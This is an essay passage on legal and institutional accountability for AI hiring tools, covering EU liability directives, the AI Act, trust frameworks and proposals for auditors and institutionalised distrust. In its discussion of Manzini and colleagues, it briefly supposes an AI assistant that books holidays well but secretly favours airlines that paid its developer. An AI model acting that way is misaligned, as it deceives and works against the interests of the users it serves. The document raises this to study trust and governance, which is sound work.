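The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have helped people harmed by AI systems get evidence by letting courts order companies to disclose it for high-risk systems. In some cases courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission said the directive would make it easier to get compensation for harms such as discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it later did so.

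Laux notes that the draft did not seem to apply where a human overseer came between the AI's output and the damage. An employer could have made itself harder to sue by adding a recruiter who approved whatever the tool recommended.

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. For the first time, it expressly treats software as a product. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) reports that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive also covers software supplied as an online service, according to a chart by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI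 Liability for Consumer Damages* says it is enough to show that the product was defective and caused harm.

This is close to what Bryson asked for, and stricter in one respect, because even a careful vendor can be liable. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. It does not cover a lost chance of a job, and under the directive's recitals, discrimination does not in itself trigger liability. If the rejection had made the applicant clinically depressed, she would be closer to having a claim, but she would still have to show that the tool was defective, which is a question about safety, and that the defect had made her ill.

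| Route | Who answers to her | What stands in her way |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination law | The employer | She needs evidence about other applicants |
| Data protection law | The employer | She has to know that software decided alone |
| AI Act | The employer, with an explanation but no compensation | The duty has no effect for hiring tools until December 2027 |
| AI Liability Directive | Either company, if it was at fault | The Commission withdrew it |
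| Product Liability Directive | The vendor, even without fault | It does not cover discrimination |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Nobody | The certifier owes her no decision and no money |

The employer is therefore the main party accountable to her, and she has little recourse against the vendor. She has no contract with the vendor, the new product rules don't cover her loss, and the AI Act makes the vendor answer to public authorities. The employer might recover money from the vendor under their contract, but that would not help her.

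The vendor escapes liability because of which harms the law covers and who holds the evidence, and the word "trustworthy" has little to do with either. Product liability is a counterexample to the critics' argument. "Defective" also describes a product, but few people think the word shields manufacturers, because the law specifies who pays for a defective product. Calling a product "trustworthy" likewise does no harm if it is clear who is responsible and who must pay.

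### In defence of the frameworks

Accountability is one of the European expert group's seven requirements, one of NIST's characteristics and one of the OECD's principles. Defenders of these frameworks can argue that it is unfair to accuse them of hiding something they list by name. This defence is rather weak, because NIST never defines the word and the expert group dropped its question about who is accountable if things go wrong.

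Their better argument is that a standard for systems gives regulators something to test. An inspector could give the screening tool thousands of pairs of applications, each pair identical except for a five-year gap in one, and compare the scores. There is no comparable test of the vendor's integrity. Angel grants that technical trustworthiness could provide rules that people can act on, standardise and audit, although she thinks the drawbacks outweigh this benefit.

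A failed test would also be evidence against the company. The applicant's discrimination claim is weak mainly because she cannot show what the tool does to people like her, and the test results would show that. Bryson's own proposals also rely on properties of systems, since nobody can trace a decision through software that keeps no logs. Without requirements for the system, a regulator would often be unable to hold the company accountable.

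The AI Act joins them by making the provider responsible for each requirement, with fines for failure. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against voluntary frameworks, under which a vendor can call its tool trustworthy and nobody can make it prove the claim. Amugongo and colleagues blur this difference by grouping ethics guidelines, toolkits and regulation as a single "compliance-oriented" approach. Their own remedy has a similar weakness. They want developers to involve communities from the first design meeting, and a committee representing all stakeholders to ensure that "accountability is shared". Consulting parents who had returned to work might well have prevented the problem with career gaps. But if the applicants' representatives share accountability for the tool, the vendor can answer a complaint by saying that they helped to design it.

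The defence works only for the harm that comes from the software. Testing the software would not cover the employer's cut-off, so somebody also has to examine the employer.

### Trust as a raw material

The defence also assumes that the people who write these texts want accountability. In *The problem with trust*, Krüger and Wilson (2022) suspect that many of them mainly want trust. They read more than 100 publications on AI and society, mostly journal articles and government strategies, and found that these treat trust in three ways that leave little room to ask whether anyone deserves it.

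Some texts call for blind trust. A World Economic Forum report says that "whether or not we are comfortable with AI may already be moot", then discusses how to build trust in it. Others treat trust as a natural resource. The Nordic Council of Ministers called it "a type of gold" for the Nordic countries, and Norway hopes, in its AI strategy, that trustworthy AI will be an advantage in global competition. A third group treats trust as a means to other ends, such as faster adoption or larger markets, and one report calls it a "lubricant".

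Krüger and Wilson call this the commodification of trust and connect it to machine learning's need for large amounts of data about people, who share their data more readily if they are trusting. A government that treats trust as a resource will ask how to get more of it, but has no particular reason to ask who should be accountable when that trust proves misplaced.

Krüger and Wilson say that their sample is selective, so it cannot show how common these attitudes are. Some of their examples are also fairly innocent. In its strategy, Germany hopes that strict data protection will build trust and so help German companies, and people whose data is safer have little reason to object to that motive. Krüger and Wilson dislike the terms "undertrust" and "overtrust" because they imply that trust can be measured. But a policymaker who worries about overtrust has at least accepted Onora O'Neill's point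 that people can trust AI too much. That is a better starting place than wanting more trust from everyone.

The thesis applies less well to hiring than to apps and public services, because the vendor gets an applicant's employment history whether or not she trusts the vendor.

### Trusting institutions instead

Critics who think the tool is the wrong thing to trust have to say what people should trust instead. In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust and says people regularly confuse the two. He counts the strangers he had relied on by half past ten one morning, including everyone in the supply chain that produced his breakfast. He could rely on them without knowing anything about their characters.

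Knowles and Richards apply a similar idea to AI, starting from the fact that most people are subject to AI more than they use it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust assumes a person who can assess the other party, decide whether to take a risk, and act on that decision. The public can rarely do any of this with AI. Like the applicant, people often don't know they have encountered it and cannot refuse it, so their distrust puts no pressure on the companies.

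According to Knowles and Richards, what the public can trust or distrust is "AI-as-an-institution", by which they mean the rules for companies that build or use AI and the people and powers that enforce them, not the companies themselves. Patients trust a stranger in a white coat because they believe a system trains doctors and strikes off bad ones. For AI, that system would need a shared understanding of what "trustworthy" means, visible penalties for those who fall short, and officials with the power to impose them.

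Their practical proposals are about auditors. Companies should document their systems in a form that outside experts can check, and the experts should build up a collection of decided cases, as courts do, so that later decisions are consistent. The public would not read the documents. It would rely on the auditors' verdict, the "sanction of authority" of the title. (Richards works at IBM, where he has helped to develop such documents.)

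Knowles and Richards go further and argue that explaining to the public how an AI system works may reduce trust, because it suggests that individuals are supposed to check the system themselves. They are right that a diagram of the model would be useless to the applicant. But they also want members of the public to bring lawsuits, which would help establish norms. The applicant can hardly sue without learning that her career gap lowered her score, so she needs an explanation of her rejection, even if she never needs one of how the software works.

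Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, do not choose between the technology and the institutions. They write about assistants that plan and act for their users, and they think a user has to consider two things about both the assistant and its developer: whether it is competent, and whether it is aligned with the user's interests and values. An assistant might be excellent at booking holidays and still favour airlines that had paid its developer. They ask for evidence at three levels:

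- the design of the assistant, including tests of how people interact with it
- the developer's practices as an organisation
- governance by third parties, so that outside bodies can act as "custodians of public trust"

All six authors worked at Google, which sells AI assistants, yet they consider good design insufficient. Models can behave in ways their developers did not predict, and nobody can foresee every use before release. The authors also describe a philosophical view that suits the applicant well. On this view, when two parties have competing interests and one cannot know the other's motives, the relationship should rest on guarantees that reduce the need for trust.

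Their scheme would need two changes to help her. It would have to cover people other than users, since she is not one. It would also have to include evidence about the employer's practices, because it does not treat the deployer separately. As it stands, a hiring tool could have good evidence at the design and developer levels while the employer set whatever cut-off it liked.

Laux suspects that the overseers will fail. Research suggests that people supervise algorithms poorly, deferring to them too much or too little and misjudging the accuracy of predictions. Some overseers lack the skill or have the wrong incentives. He borrows a remedy from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions through elections, courts and the separation of powers. Reinhardt also recommends institutionalised distrust for AI, but Laux works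 out what it would involve in six principles, written mainly for public bodies. The examples apply these principles to the screening tool.

| Principle | Example for the screening tool | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The employer shows by experiment that its recruiters catch unfair scores | People disagree about which scores are unfair |
| Periodical mandates | The vendor has to change auditors every few years | New auditors know less |
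| Collective decisions | Three people review a sample of rejections | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
| Limited competence of institutions | A second body can challenge the first auditor's findings | Power may pass to the less skilled body |
| Justiciability and accountability | The applicant can appeal, and sue if the oversight was negligent | She needs reasons and information first |
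| Transparency | The employer discloses that nobody reads applications below the cut-off | The disclosure has to make sense to a layperson |

Reviewing rejected applications would probably do the most good. Laux distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision as it is made from those who check it afterwards. The employer has no overseers of the first kind for applicants below the cut-off, and hiring enough recruiters to read every application would defeat the purpose of the tool. Having three people read 200 rejected applications a month would cost little, and they would soon notice how many capable candidates had a gap in their employment.

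Laux admits that the principles conflict with one another. Rotating auditors makes them harder to capture but also less experienced, so he suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of skill. He is also more confident that the six principles would correct bad incentives than that they would improve competence.

### Who checks the regulator

Under all of these proposals, the applicant has to depend on an auditor, a regulator or a court, which raises O'Neill's question again: who will guard the guardians? Knowles and Richards themselves write that congressional hearings with Facebook showed that elected officials were too ignorant of the technology to write good laws about it or punish companies that misbehave.

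Aviation is the usual example of effective regulation, but it also shows how regulation can fail. Before two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the aircraft. Passengers who trusted the regulator were partly trusting the manufacturer without knowing it. But regulators in China and Europe grounded the aircraft before the American agency did. All three could make mistakes, and it helped that each could act without the others' permission.

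That supports Laux's principle of limiting any single institution's power, but not his suggestion that market competition between providers of oversight could achieve this. Chinese and European regulators had no customers to lose by grounding an aircraft, whereas auditors who compete for a vendor's fees risk losing customers if their findings are unfavorable. So do the auditors whom frontier developers will hire under the Illinois law.

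Relying on a regulator still requires trust, but that trust is easier for a job applicant to justify. She would have to judge one regulator instead of every vendor whose software might score her. The regulator earns nothing from the sale of hiring tools, and it can demand test results that she cannot get. If it neglects its duties, courts, legislators and journalists can expose it, and they are more likely to notice a negligent agency than a single unfair rejection.

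A regulator does not deserve trust as soon as a law creates it. Knowles and Richards want institutions to announce when they have found a harmful system and removed it from use, because people judge an institution by the rules they see it enforce. For hiring tools under the AI Act, people will see no enforcement before December 2027. After that, the authorities could report each year how many tools they had tested and which ones they had ordered vendors to correct or withdraw. If an authority reported no cases at all, an applicant could not tell whether the tools were fair or the authority had not checked them.
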